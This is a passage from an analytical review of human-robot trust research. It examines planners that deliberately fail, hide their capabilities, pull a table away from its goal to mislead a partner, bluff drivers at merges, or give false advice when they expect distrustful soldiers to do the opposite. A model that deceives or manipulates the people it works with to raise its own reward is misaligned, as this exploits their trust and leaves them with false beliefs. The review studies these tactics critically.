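Real people might react to deliberate failures differently from the simulated person. The model represents trust as a single number, so when the robot fails with a bottle, the simulated person also doubts its ability with the glass. A real person might decide that the robot has trouble with plastic bottles in particular, or that it has broken down altogether. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may be too simple and suggest modelling trust in each of the robot's functions separately. If the failures work, they leave the person with a false idea of how well the robot handles bottles, which matters in judging whether the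 tactic is manipulative.

The person in this example doesn't know that the robot drops the glass nine times in ten. By Chen and colleagues' formula, someone who knew this would leave the glass to the robot less than once in a thousand times. Telling the person would therefore work much better than failing with three bottles, and nothing would be lost. Chen and colleagues point out that people use language for this purpose, but their robot arm cannot speak.

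### Asking for help

The robot in *When To Seek Help* can ask the person to collect a hard object instead of trying itself. It earns 3 points for collecting an object alone and 1 for asking the person to do it, gets 0 if the person interrupts, and loses 4 if it fails. It succeeds with 97 per cent of easy objects and 75 per cent of hard ones. Under the optimal policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with hard ones until the probability that trust is high passes about 0.73.

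The robot would follow almost the same rule if it cared only about the current object. When nobody interrupts, trying a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. People let the robot try 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high and 43 per cent of the time when it was low, so a try is worth 1.18 points with a trusting person and 0.54 with a distrustful one. Asking is always worth 1. If *b* is the probability that trust is high, the two options are equally good when

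$$1.18\,b + 0.54\,(1-b) = 1$$

which gives *b* ≈ 0.73 (before rounding the rewards), the same as the published threshold. The robot asks a distrustful person for help mainly because that person would probably interrupt it anyway. Any trust it gains by asking is a bonus.

In a test with 18 people, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with a robot that never asked for help (p = 0.0007). A score of 84 is about as good as the task allows, since a robot that tried everything alone and was never interrupted would average about 81. People also trusted the trust-aware robot more afterwards, rating it 50.7 on average on a questionnaire, compared with 44.9 for the other robot (p = 0.034).

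It is less certain that asking for help repairs trust. In the two-level model, a request for help with a hard object turned low trust into high trust with a probability of 0.13, but the standard error was 0.17. The result is clearer in the follow-up by Mangalindan and Srivastava, in which the supervisor also had to track a moving ball on another screen. There, a request for help with a hard object adds 0.52 to trust after the usual 8 per cent loss. This raises trust from 4 out of 10 to 4.2, but lowers it from 8 to 7.9. Trust stays level at 6.5, so asking for help tends to move people towards that moderate level from either direction. A failure with a hard object would lower trust from 4 to 3.3 and from 8 to 6.9.

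If the table-clearing robot could ask the person to take the glass, it would avoid the likely loss of 7.8 points and keep the reward for the bottles. Asking would also show the person which object the robot finds difficult, which deliberately failing with a bottle does not.

Speech can also help a robot keep trust it hasn't earned. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* reports that long explanations worked best for repairing low trust, while denial worked best for preventing a loss of trust after a failure. A planner that used this model only to keep trust high might therefore have the robot deny its mistakes.

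### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, reward the robot for giving the person an accurate idea of its abilities. Their planner, the Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP (TICC-POMDP), is for a robot that helps someone without knowing their goal or what they can do. The person doesn't know what the robot can do either. The robot infers the person's goal and abilities from their actions, and tracks what the person probably believes about the robot's abilities.

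The planner represents these beliefs about ability as running totals of successes and failures, much like the Beta model of trust. But it keeps separate totals for each type of action, so a failure with one object does not affect the person's confidence in the robot's ability with another.

At every step, the robot earns a calibration reward for how closely the person's belief about its abilities matches the truth. For an action that either succeeds or fails, the reward used in the paper works out as

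$$1-|\text{believed chance of success}-\text{true chance of success}|$$

Suppose a person thinks a robot has an 80 per cent chance of moving the wine glass safely, when the true chance is 10 per cent. The calibration reward is then 0.3, and it rises to 0.7 if the person's estimate falls to 40 per cent. If the true chance were 95 per cent, the same drop in the person's estimate would lower the reward from 0.85 to 0.45. The planner therefore has an incentive to correct the person's belief in either direction, but not to make a competent robot look incompetent.

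The robot and the person can both choose "failure actions" to show what they cannot do. Lee and colleagues recommend that the robot gesture rather than actually fail. In their experiment, the robot hovered its hand above some sweets to show that it couldn't pick them up. A failure action therefore openly shows a real limitation, whereas the table-clearing robot pretends to be unable to move bottles that it can move.

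Lee and colleagues tested the planner with 28 people, who each worked with a robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The robot could not pick up the sweets, and the person could not pick up a cleaning product. Some cups had faults that people couldn't see, and the robot was better at choosing good ones. Neither could complete the list alone in the six turns each had.

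Each pair played five rounds. After Lee and colleagues excluded four people who failed a consistency check, the pairs with the TICC planner earned significantly more reward over the last three rounds than those with a standard planner (p = 0.002). People in the TICC pairs also reported higher trust at the end (p = 0.037), and their beliefs about what the robot could do became more accurate over the rounds.

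The standard planner also tried to infer the person's goal, but it had no model of either partner's abilities and no calibration reward. The experiment therefore tests all the differences between the planners together and cannot show how much the calibration reward or the hovering gesture contributed. By the end, people also had a better idea of what the robot couldn't do, so their higher trust doesn't mean they thought it could do everything.

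## What changes when trust is a belief about the robot's aims?

The people in the missions so far judge whether the robot can do its job and whether its advice is right. People also work out a robot's objective by watching what it does. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh study a person who does this. They use "trust" in a narrower sense, to mean the person's assumption that the robot acts only to achieve its objective, and never to change what the person believes about it. A robot that plans around this assumption can mislead someone without giving any advice, by moving in a way that suggests the wrong objective.

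### Who carries the plates?

Losey and Sadigh model the interaction as a two-player game. At each step, the person and the robot both see the situation and act at the same time. The robot knows its own reward and the person's. The person knows only their own, so they keep a probability for each objective the robot might have and revise it after every action.

In their example, the two are setting a table in two steps. Either can bring up to two plates at each step, but they can't both carry at once. At the end, each earns one point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Bringing *u* plates costs the carrier *θu*², where *θ* is the carrier's effort weight. The robot's weight is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. (The worked figures in this section are calculations from the published settings, except where the text credits them to a paper.)

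What the robot should do depends on how it models the person. A conservative robot acts as if the person already knew its objective. An optimistic robot assumes that it can make the person believe in any objective it likes. A robot can also treat the person as rational, which means that they know it may be trying to influence them and allow for that. A trusting person learns from the robot's actions too, but assumes that the robot is conservative. Losey and Sadigh calculated these results:

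| Robot's approach | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Models a trusting person | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Models a rational person who thinks all weights up to 1.5 equally likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Models a rational person who expects a low weight | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

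Bringing one plate is worth 1 − *θ* to the robot and bringing two is worth 2 − 4*θ*. A conservative robot therefore brings two plates if its weight *θ* is below 1/3, and one if its weight is between 1/3 and 1. When a trusting person sees the robot bring one plate, they conclude that its weight is between 1/3 and 1. If they first thought all weights up to 1.5 were equally likely, their average estimate is now 2/3, although the true weight is 0.2. Thinking that the robot finds carrying hard, they bring two plates themselves. The robot has given up one plate, worth 1 point, to save 1.4 points of effort. The person's reward is half what it would have been with a conservative robot.

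A rational person can work out that this trick benefits any robot with a weight above 1/7, so they learn less from a single plate. But if they started with no idea of the robot's weight, their estimate is 4/7 and they still carry the plates. They avoid the trick only if they already had good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot, whereas a trusting person with the same reason still falls for it.

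The example also relies on an assumption about who carries the plates when either the person or the robot could. At the second step, the person gains 1 point by bringing two plates, but would gain just as much by letting the robot bring one more.

The robot has the same objective in every row of the table, with an effort weight of 0.2. As with advice in the gear mission, the assumed model of the person determines whether the robot misleads them.

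### Exaggerating to teach and to mislead

A trusting person assumes that each action is the one a conservative robot would choose. A robot that knows this can predict what the person will believe after each possible action, and how that belief will change what they do next. It may then accept a worse result now to get more help later. The person does not account for this trade-off, so they treat the whole action as evidence of what the robot wants. If the robot benefits from correcting a mistaken belief, it exaggerates its actions to teach the person. If the robot and the person have different objectives, the robot may instead benefit from a false belief, and the same calculation then leads it to deceive.

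Both effects appear in Losey and Sadigh's simulation of a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal for ten seconds. Each had an objective that rewarded the table ending up at the goal and penalised their own effort. The robot's effort weight averaged 5 and the person's averaged 1, but the person initially believed the robot's was only about 0.1.

The conservative and optimistic robots always pushed towards the goal. The robot that modelled the person as trusting began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person took this as a sign that the robot put a high value on its own effort, and pushed harder. This robot used more total effort than either of the others, but its overall cost was lower because the table finished closer to the goal. The person's cost was lower too. The faster the simulated person learned, the less the robot pulled away from the goal.

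The person had underestimated how much weight the robot gave to avoiding effort, so they learned something true from the pull. Losey and Sadigh also describe the pull as misleading, because it made the robot seem uninterested in a goal it actually had. Misleading the person left them better off with the table but worse off with the plates.

The tactic depends on the person drawing the expected conclusion. When the simulated person never learned, or expected the robot to repeat its latest action, the two simpler robots could do better. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot unsure about its partner should start by assuming that the person learns quickly, because it will then exaggerate less.

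They also ran an experiment in which ten people used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart. Each person did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that tipped the pendulum over at the start. The second robot's aims were to get the pendulum upright and to have the person do the balancing. The latter aim could suit rehabilitation, where patients may come to rely too much on assistance. People were active for more of the time with this robot (p < 0.001), but the pendulum was upright for less of the time (p < 0.05).

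A pendulum that keeps falling needs more attention whatever the person thinks the robot wants, so the extra activity is weak evidence that people were drawing conclusions about its aims. The questionnaire gives stronger evidence. On a seven-point scale, people rated their understanding of the robot's objective at 5.45 for the helpful robot and 5.05 for the other, which was not a significant difference. But their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, so they misjudged the second robot's aim while feeling about as sure that they understood it. Losey and Sadigh wrote the tipping rule by hand, inspired by the trusting model, so the experiment doesn't test a policy that a planner computed.

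A robot may have reason to hide what it can do even when it has exactly the same reward as the person. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) considers a person and a robot arm building a tower together. The person doesn't know the arm's type, meaning whether it can reach the large blocks. The arm needs time to show them, and they may need several turns to understand and adjust. The paper proves that under some conditions the team does better if a capable arm builds the same small tower as a limited one. This is more likely when the task is short or the person learns slowly. In experiments with 43 people, participants earned more in short interactions with robots that hid their type, and rated them about as highly as transparent ones. The arm leaves the person uncertain about its type, whereas the plate-carrying robot gives them a false belief.

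### When people get used to the robot

People who meet the same robot repeatedly may learn to see through its tactics. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested an automated car that earned more reward the more it slowed the person down. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield to it or pass, and ten others drove a simulated car with a steering wheel. Each person met the automated car 36 times. By the end, the online group passed it more often and the drivers got further along the road (both p < 0.001). The drivers had practised to an expert standard beforehand, so better driving skill is unlikely to be the main reason they improved.

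As a remedy, Sagheb and colleagues add a reward for keeping the person unsure whether the robot aims to avoid a collision. They acknowledge that such robots may mislead people. In a test with 11 people who repeatedly crossed paths with a drone, this reward made the drone switch at random between giving way early and giving way late. It spent less time backing away than a predictable drone did. This is imperfect evidence that the drone influenced people, because the time it spends backing away also depends on its own rule for when to yield.

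Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, model how a person's way of responding to a robot changes over many encounters. They call a robot's policy influential if it changes the person's behaviour and raises the robot's own expected reward. The definition does not include the person's reward. Twenty people drove alongside a car that used this framework and two comparison cars, 60 times each. The framework's car held people back more than the other two did. People also found it less predictable and said they changed their driving more in response to it.

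### Whose interests does BAIT protect?

The lane-merging controller in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, July 2026) is designed to keep this kind of influence over a driver without losing so much trust. It represents the driver's view of the robot as a number, *φ*, from 0 if they see it as assertive to 1 if they expect it to give way. It also tracks how much weight the driver currently gives to getting ahead and to avoiding a collision. In the model, a driver who expects the robot to give way becomes more aggressive.

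The robot can't observe either quantity, so it uses a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. It has 20 guesses about the driver's belief, each with 50 guesses about their current priorities. The evidence is how the driver acts and how the gap between the cars changes. At every step, the planner samples 100 possible sequences of its own actions and predicts the driver's behaviour and belief five seconds ahead. It effectively rules out any sequence with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge, and scores the others with a mixture of two costs:

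$$C_{\text{influence}}=0.8\,(1-H)^2+0.2\,\phi^2, \qquad C_{\text{trust}}=0.9\,H^2+0.1\,(1-\phi)^2$$

*H* is the driver's uncertainty about whether the robot will give way. It is 1 when *φ* is 0.5, and 0 when *φ* is 0 or 1.

| Driver's belief *φ* | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sure the robot will not give way) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 1 (sure the robot will give way) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

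The influence cost penalises the robot for being predictable, and most of all for looking easy to exploit. It is lowest when the driver is unsure but suspects that the robot will push in. The trust cost penalises unpredictability, which helps the driver somewhat, but it does not depend on whether the driver's belief is true. If the driver is certain that the robot will give way, the trust cost is zero even when the robot is about to merge. The calibration reward that Lee and colleagues gave their shopping robot would fall in that case, because it depends on the accuracy of the person's belief.

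The adaptive version of BAIT uses either the trust cost or the influence cost at any one time. It switches to the influence cost when fewer than three of its last five merges have succeeded or when *φ* rises above 0.7, and returns to the trust cost when neither is true. Since the trust cost is lowest at *φ* = 1, the robot may encourage the driver to expect courtesy and then behave less predictably once they do. The driver also benefits from the trust cost only while enough of the robot's merges succeed. BAIT otherwise protects the driver mainly by limiting collision risk, and it does not count the time they lose by yielding.

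Mun and colleagues first tested the controller on simulated drivers, in 30 runs of 20 merges. Drivers covered a total distance of 1,958 with the trust cost alone and 1,534 with the influence cost alone, about 22 per cent less. A predictable but assertive robot held them back no more than the trust cost alone did (1,963). They conclude that influence comes from being unpredictable, not from seeming assertive. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when very uncertain about what the robot would do, and aggressive after several steps of being fairly sure, whatever the robot was going to do, so the simulation could hardly have shown a predictable robot holding drivers back. People who learn that a car never gives way might well let it in.

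Thirty people then drove through 20 merges with each version. The adaptive robot held them back more than the trust-only robot did (p < 0.01), and about as much as the influence-only one. People's median ratings of their trust in the car to behave safely were 5 out of 7 for the trust-only robot, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for the influence-only one. Their median ratings for comfort were 5, 4 and 2. So adaptive switching reduced the loss of trust, but trust in the adaptive robot was still below the middle of the scale. Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive version on a real car, which merged successfully in front of a human driver in repeated trials.

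In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong argue that deliberate unpredictability can be criticised as "strategic dishonesty". They propose that the car commit publicly to a rule for when it signals. At a junction, it always nudges forward if it intends to go, and sometimes nudges forward as a bluff when it intends to wait. With their settings, drivers expect the car to go 20 per cent of the time, and it bluffs about 22 per cent of the time when it intends to wait. Nearly half of its nudges are therefore bluffs, but a collision would be so serious that a driver who knows this should still be careful.

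In their simulation, drivers took care at 38 per cent of crossings, compared with the 20 per cent expected if the car nudged only when it meant to go. This differs from the plate-carrying robot's trick because the drivers know the rule. That knowledge is an assumption of the simulation, and on a real road someone would have to tell people that the car bluffs, and how often.

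## Which model do people fit, and what does a wrong guess cost?

In the gear mission, a robot gives false advice if it expects distrustful soldiers to do the opposite of what it says, and honest advice if it expects them to use their own judgement. Guo and colleagues programmed each simulated soldier to behave in one of these two ways, so their simulation cannot show which is more realistic. They cite only one study, from social psychology, as evidence that people might do the opposite of what a robot advises.

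### The evidence offered for reverse psychology

Guo and colleagues cite *Do people use reverse psychology?* (MacDonald, Nail and Harper, 2011) to support the idea that people may do exactly the opposite of what a robot suggests. But MacDonald and colleagues studied people who use reverse psychology on others, by arguing for one thing in the hope that the listener will do another. According to the news site Gizmodo, about two-thirds of the 200 students they surveyed said they used the tactic fairly regularly. In the gear mission, these students would be in the robot's position, not the soldier's, so the survey is at best indirect evidence of how common it is for a soldier to do the opposite of what an adviser says.

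Some cases in the survey have nothing to do with distrust. Nail told Gizmodo that some students seemed to put themselves down in front of friends, hoping for reassurance. A friend who replies "that's not true" contradicts the speaker out of kindness.

*Reactance* could give a soldier a reason to invert advice. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people become uncomfortable when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, and try to restore it. Simply Psychology's online guide *Reverse Psychology* uses this theory to explain why reverse psychology can work. But reactance is a response to pressure, so a soldier might defy a bossy robot they believed was right and ignore a polite one they distrusted. In the reverse-psychology model only trust matters, so evidence of reactance to robots would support a different model, in which the wording of the advice also matters.

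People can also learn to do the opposite of what they are advised when the advice is usually wrong. In the news-station experiment by Schulz and colleagues, participants generally learned to do this with experts who were right only 25 per cent of the time. An honest robot in the gear mission is right about 75 per cent of the time, so soldiers who learned like this would come to follow it. A robot that always lied would be right about 25 per cent of the time, like those experts. A planner that wrongly assumed reverse psychology might therefore teach soldiers to behave as it expected, if the mission lasted long enough for them to notice the pattern.

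### Experiments with the search task

In 2022, Bhat and colleagues ran a study with 45 people to test a planner that assumed reverse psychology and received extra reward for gaining trust. They told participants that the drone was imperfect but that its recommendations would help them protect the soldier's health and save time. Participants received $20, plus up to $10 depending on how well they did both.

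The published results describe how trust changed, including the three types of trust dynamics, and do not test the behaviour model. The Beta model's update does not use the person's choices, so the model could fit the ratings equally well whether people did the opposite of what the drone advised or decided for themselves. Bhat and colleagues do not report how often people rejected the drone's advice. They conclude that future studies should consider other behaviour models.

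In their later experiments, they assumed the bounded-rationality disuse model instead. They also changed the screen to help people make their own decisions. Each person searched 40 houses three times, each time with a different robot. One robot assumed that the person shared its values. Another learned the person's values to predict their trust and behaviour, but still planned for its own reward. The third, the adaptive robot, learned the person's values and adopted them. Participants did not know which robot they had.

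These experiments appear in three publications whose samples overlap. Bhat and colleagues first reported results from 12 people and said they were collecting more data. Their book chapter reports on 24 people, and a conference paper describes two experiments, with 30 and 24 people. The 24 people in the chapter are almost certainly those in the conference paper's second experiment, because the average age, number of women and main results are identical. The original 12 may also be among them. The reported samples add up to 90, but they represent between 54 and 66 different people, all students at the University of Michigan.

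The two experiments in the conference paper differed in what the robots assumed about people's values at the start. In the first, the robots used the average weights for health and time that Bhat and colleagues had estimated from the 2022 participants. In the second, they treated every possible weight as equally likely. The adaptive robot helped only in the second experiment. People's average trust in it there was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the robot that assumed shared values and 0.45 for the one that learned their values but kept its own (p < 0.001 and p = 0.003). People also reported a lower workload with it.

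With the good starting estimate, average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three robots. The adaptive robot had little left to learn, and people said they would be less willing to rely on it than on the robot that assumed shared values (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that its adjustments may have made it seem less predictable. Their participants were similar to one another, so an average from earlier students was a good guide to the new ones. Such an average might be much less useful in a more varied population.

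Neither experiment found a significant difference in team performance, measured as a weighted average of the health and time remaining at the end. Starting with a poor estimate of people's values therefore clearly lowered trust, but did not detectably worsen performance. The experiments did not test the effect of a wrong trust-behaviour model, because all three robots used the same one.

### A rough test of the two models

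Bhat and colleagues also counted how often people chose the recommended action, which allows a rough comparison of the behaviour models. If people follow with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise do the opposite, the average number of agreements in 40 houses should be 40 times average trust. The disuse model predicts more agreements, because people who decide for themselves sometimes agree with the robot. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages, as are the other worked figures below unless the text credits them to a paper.

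| Starting estimate of values | Robot | Average trust | Agreements in 40 | Reverse psychology predicts | *q* needed for disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Assumes shared values | 0.42 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 0.49 |
| Uninformed | Learns, keeps its own values | 0.45 | 28.7 | 18.0 | 0.49 |
| Uninformed | Adaptive | 0.65 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 0.69 |
| Informed | Assumes shared values | 0.73 | 36.0 | 29.2 | 0.63 |
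| Informed | Learns, keeps its own values | 0.71 | 35.3 | 28.4 | 0.59 |
| Informed | Adaptive | 0.72 | 36.0 | 28.8 | 0.64 |

In every row, people agreed with the robot far more often than reverse psychology predicts. The difference ranges from 7 to 11 houses, which is about three standard errors or more even on cautious assumptions. The disuse model can match each row with a plausible value of *q*, the chance that a person's own judgement picks the recommended action.

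This supports disuse less than it may seem to. The disuse model can match any number of agreements above the reverse-psychology prediction, because *q* is free to vary. A fair test would require predicting *q* from the threat level and the person's values before looking at their choices. Bhat and colleagues recorded trust, the recommendation, the threat level and the choice at every house, but the published averages don't show how these varied together.

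The table is also consistent with people ignoring the robot completely, if their own judgement matched its advice about 70 per cent of the time with the first robot and 89 per cent with the adaptive one. Bhat and colleagues favour something close to this explanation. They think people made similar choices with all three robots, and only the adaptive robot learned to recommend what they would have chosen anyway. On this account, people came to trust a robot because its advice matched their choices, and their trust had little effect on how often they agreed with it.

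The number of agreements rises by about 7.5 between the first and third rows, and the disuse model would attribute the rise differently. If *q* had stayed at 0.49, the increase in trust alone would have added 4.7 agreements. The other 2.8 would have come from advice that was closer to people's own choices.

The adaptive robot's success is some evidence against automatic inversion, in which people reject advice whatever its merits. The robot learned people's values from their choices. If people had inverted automatically, their choices would not have reflected their values, and the robot would have had no reliable way to improve its recommendations. It might still have improved by luck, since most participants cared more about health than time and the robot began with no preference between them.

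### What the slider can and cannot show

The table also treats trust ratings as probabilities. Participants rated their trust in the recommendations on a slider from 0 to 100, and someone who chose 42 may not have meant that they would follow 42 per cent of them. Guo and colleagues set the chance of following a recommendation equal to trust only to simplify their simulation. Their general model also allows other curves in which that chance rises with trust.

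If a person with trust of 0.42 follows the robot 70 per cent of the time, reverse psychology fits the first row exactly. A single curve, with following rising as trust rises, could pass close to all six rows. The agreement counts are therefore evidence against the version of reverse psychology used in the simulation, but not against every version.

But with such a curve, the robot would have much less reason to give false advice. If people followed 70 per cent of recommendations at a trust of 0.42, false advice at the last building would benefit the robot only at some level of trust below 0.42, instead of everywhere below 0.5. A planner with this model would give truthful advice to many people whom Guo and colleagues' planner would mislead.

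The results of Wang and colleagues' experiment on the gear scenario are less clear-cut. When the robot gave no explanation, average trust was 0.73 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and people complied with 84 per cent of its advice, again more than reverse psychology predicts. With explanations, trust rose to 0.86 and 0.88, and compliance was 86 per cent in both cases, almost exactly what reverse psychology predicts. But as Wang and colleagues suggest, these people were probably working out when to believe the robot, rather than doing the opposite of what it advised. Neither behaviour model allows for this, because in both, people are equally likely to follow good and bad advice.

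### How common would inversion have to be?

Real people may not fit either model completely. Suppose that a person follows the robot with probability *f*, does the opposite out of defiance with probability *i*, and otherwise uses their own judgement. Their own judgement leads to the same choice whatever the robot recommends, so it makes no difference to which advice is better. At the last building, honest advice therefore saves

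$$(f-i)\,D$$

compared with false advice, where *D* is again the difference in expected cost between the two actions. With *f* = *t* and *i* = 1 − *t*, this is the reverse-psychology result from earlier, and with *i* = 0 it is the disuse result. False advice pays only if the person defies the robot more often than they follow it.

The agreement counts show that people rejected about 30 per cent of the least trusted robot's recommendations, so they defied at most that share. If they followed recommendations in proportion to their trust, they followed 42 per cent, and honest advice would have been better on average even if every rejection was defiance. With the informed starting estimate, people rejected only about 10 per cent.

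A few people may have behaved differently from the average. Trust varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some probably had average trust near 0.2. If such a person follows a fifth of the advice, the robot would gain from false advice if the person also defied more than a fifth. The published averages don't rule that out, and they come from robots that most people had some reason to trust. Someone who had just caught a robot lying might be more defiant.

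### Trust predicts behaviour only in part

Both models assume that a planner can predict behaviour from trust. Chen and colleagues tested this on people supervising the table-clearing robot by comparing their trust-based model with one in which people's belief in the robot never changed. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed choices are under a model (closer to zero is better), was −153.37 for the trust-based model and −156.40 for the other. The choices were therefore about 21 times as probable under the trust-based model.

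The trust-based model fits better, but it also has more parameters to adjust. It needs a slope and an intercept for each of the three types of object, plus a measure of the noise in the trust ratings, while the simpler model needs only one fixed belief for each type. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule of thumb, each additional parameter should raise the log-likelihood by at least 1. The four extra parameters raised it by only 3.03 in total, so by this rule the better fit does not justify them. The rule is only a rough guide here because Chen and colleagues estimated their models with a Bayesian method. They concluded that trust improved the predictions and attributed the low likelihoods to large differences between people.

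People sometimes keep following a robot after they have stopped trusting it. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes experiments in which a robot offered to guide people through a simulated maze. In one version, people could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. When the robot guided them badly, they reported less trust in it, but many still chose to use it in a second maze. Wagner and colleagues concluded from participants' comments that those who no longer trusted the robot still thought its guidance was better than none.

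Trust and behaviour were more closely related when the experimenters described the same task as an emergency, in which participants had to find the exit in time to survive. After one failure, the number who chose to follow the robot fell by 50 per cent, about as much as reported trust. With the cash bonus, the number had fallen by only 30 per cent. The stakes therefore affected how much trust mattered, as they do in Chen and colleagues' model but not in the models for the gear mission.

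Wagner and colleagues then staged an emergency in a real building. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, sometimes circling in another room on the way. While the participant was reading, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off the fire alarms. The robot then pointed in a different direction from both an emergency exit sign and the way the participant had come in. Of the 29 people who had seen the robot make a mistake, 27 followed it or stood by it. All 13 who had seen no mistake followed it.

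If the mistake had lowered people's trust, these results are hard to explain with either behaviour model. The reverse psychology model predicts that distrustful people would go the other way. The disuse model predicts that they would use their own judgement, and they had the exit sign and a known route to guide them. But many participants concentrated on the robot and did not notice the sign. Some said that they did not feel in immediate danger, or assumed that the smoke was part of the experiment. Someone who sees only one route will take it whether or not they trust the robot. In the disuse formula, this person's *q* is close to 1, so their choice is almost no evidence of trust.

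People also comply with more unusual requests. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015) in which participants carried out an odd request from a robot despite its earlier errors. Wagner and colleagues also describe a study in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in.

People may also infer how much they trust a robot from what they have just done. After the staged emergency, 81 per cent said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think these people were inferring their trust from their own behaviour. The same could have happened in Bhat and colleagues' experiments, because the trust slider appeared after each choice, on a screen that reminded people what they had chosen. If so, the ratings would make trust look like a better predictor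 of behaviour than it is. Patton and Wickens found that published correlations between trust and dependence were low on average, even without correcting for this.

### The cost of assuming the wrong model

Guo and colleagues also simulated missions in which the robot had the wrong model of the soldier. The table gives the average scores for a robot that had an accurate scan and sought only the mission reward. The cost is the difference between the two scores.

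| Starting trust | How the soldier behaves | Robot has the right model | Robot has the wrong model | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Reverse psychology | −768 | −878 | 110 |
| 0.33 | Disuse | −711 | −809 | 98 |
| 0.67 | Reverse psychology | −798 | −801 | 3 |
| 0.67 | Disuse | −700 | −716 | 16 |

When trust starts at 0.33, a wrong model lowers the score by about 14 per cent in both cases. When trust starts at 0.67, the losses are much smaller, and the difference of 3 points could be due to chance.

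Guo and colleagues explain that the two behaviour models differ most when trust is low. In the formulas for a single building, the better and worse actions differ in cost by 23.3 points, averaged over all threat levels. At a trust of one third, a robot that assumes the wrong model loses a third of this, or 7.8 points, whichever model the soldier fits.

Over the mission, honest advice raises the reverse-psychology soldier's trust towards 0.5, where the robot has no influence, while false advice would have made the soldier more predictable. With a disuse soldier, false advice keeps lowering trust, so the soldier listens less and each further piece of false advice does less harm. If the robot gives the same kind of advice at all 15 buildings, the calculated total loss is about 112 points for the reverse-psychology soldier and 100 for the disuse soldier. The simulated losses were 110 and 98.

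When trust starts at 0.67, both planners begin with honest advice, so it makes little difference which model is right. They differ only if early failures lower trust to about 0.5. At that level, a reverse-psychology soldier is equally likely to follow the advice or do the opposite, so false advice barely changes the score for the current building. A disuse soldier still follows half the advice, and false advice lowers the score by about 11.7 points per building. This is why the planner that wrongly assumes reverse psychology loses more at high trust than the planner that wrongly assumes disuse.

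A more accurate scan improved the score whenever the robot had the right model, but lowered it from −803 to −809 when the robot wrongly assumed reverse psychology, meaning that a distrustful soldier would do the opposite of what it recommended. Under that assumption, the robot used its better knowledge of the right action to recommend the wrong one more reliably, and the soldier sometimes took the advice.

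The disuse soldier would do better with no robot than with one that wrongly assumes reverse psychology. Using only the intelligence estimate, the soldier would score about −735. An accurate robot with the right model raises that score by 24 points, while one that wrongly assumes reverse psychology lowers it by 74. The robot with the wrong model also leaves the soldier's trust at 0.22 at the end of the mission, compared with 0.48 for the honest robot, and any later mission with the same soldier would start from that lower level.

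The simulated costs also suggest which model to use when the designer is unsure. For soldiers who start with a trust of 0.33, assuming disuse gives the better expected score unless the chance that the soldier uses reverse psychology is above

$$\frac{98}{98+110}\approx 0.47$$

or 47 per cent. For soldiers who start at 0.67, the corresponding figure is about 84 per cent, although the small costs make it imprecise. Nothing in the human experiments suggests that inversion is anywhere near that common, so disuse is the safer assumption on the score alone.

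A robot that wrongly assumed reverse psychology might have trouble discovering its mistake. Guo and colleagues' planner could not discover it, because it does not learn from the soldier's choices. A planner that did learn from them would still learn very little while it was giving false advice. Suppose a soldier with trust of one third reaches a building where the intelligence estimate puts the chance of a threat at 90 per cent.

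| Robot recommends | Reverse-psychology soldier wears the gear | Disuse soldier wears the gear |
|---|---|---|
| No gear (false advice) | 67% | 60% |
| Gear (honest advice) | 33% | 93% |

After false advice, both soldiers usually wear the gear, the reverse-psychology soldier to defy the robot and the disuse soldier because the intelligence points to a threat. The disuse soldier's choice therefore looks to the robot like the defiance it predicted.

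Honest advice separates the two much more clearly than false advice. If the soldier is using the disuse rule, one honest recommendation at this building provides as much evidence, on average, as about 80 false ones (measured by the expected log-likelihood ratio). The mission has only 15 buildings, so a robot that gave false advice at all of them would probably still believe at the end that the soldier was doing the opposite of what it said.

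## Can the robot be given a reason to stay honest?

When the robot expects a distrustful soldier to do the opposite of what it says, false advice earns it more mission reward than honest advice. Guo and colleagues try to correct this by changing the reward. Their trust-seeking reward adds a bonus each time the robot's advice raises trust. In their trust dynamics model, this happens whenever the advice proves right about the threat. The bonus at building *k* is

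$$\lambda(k)=\frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

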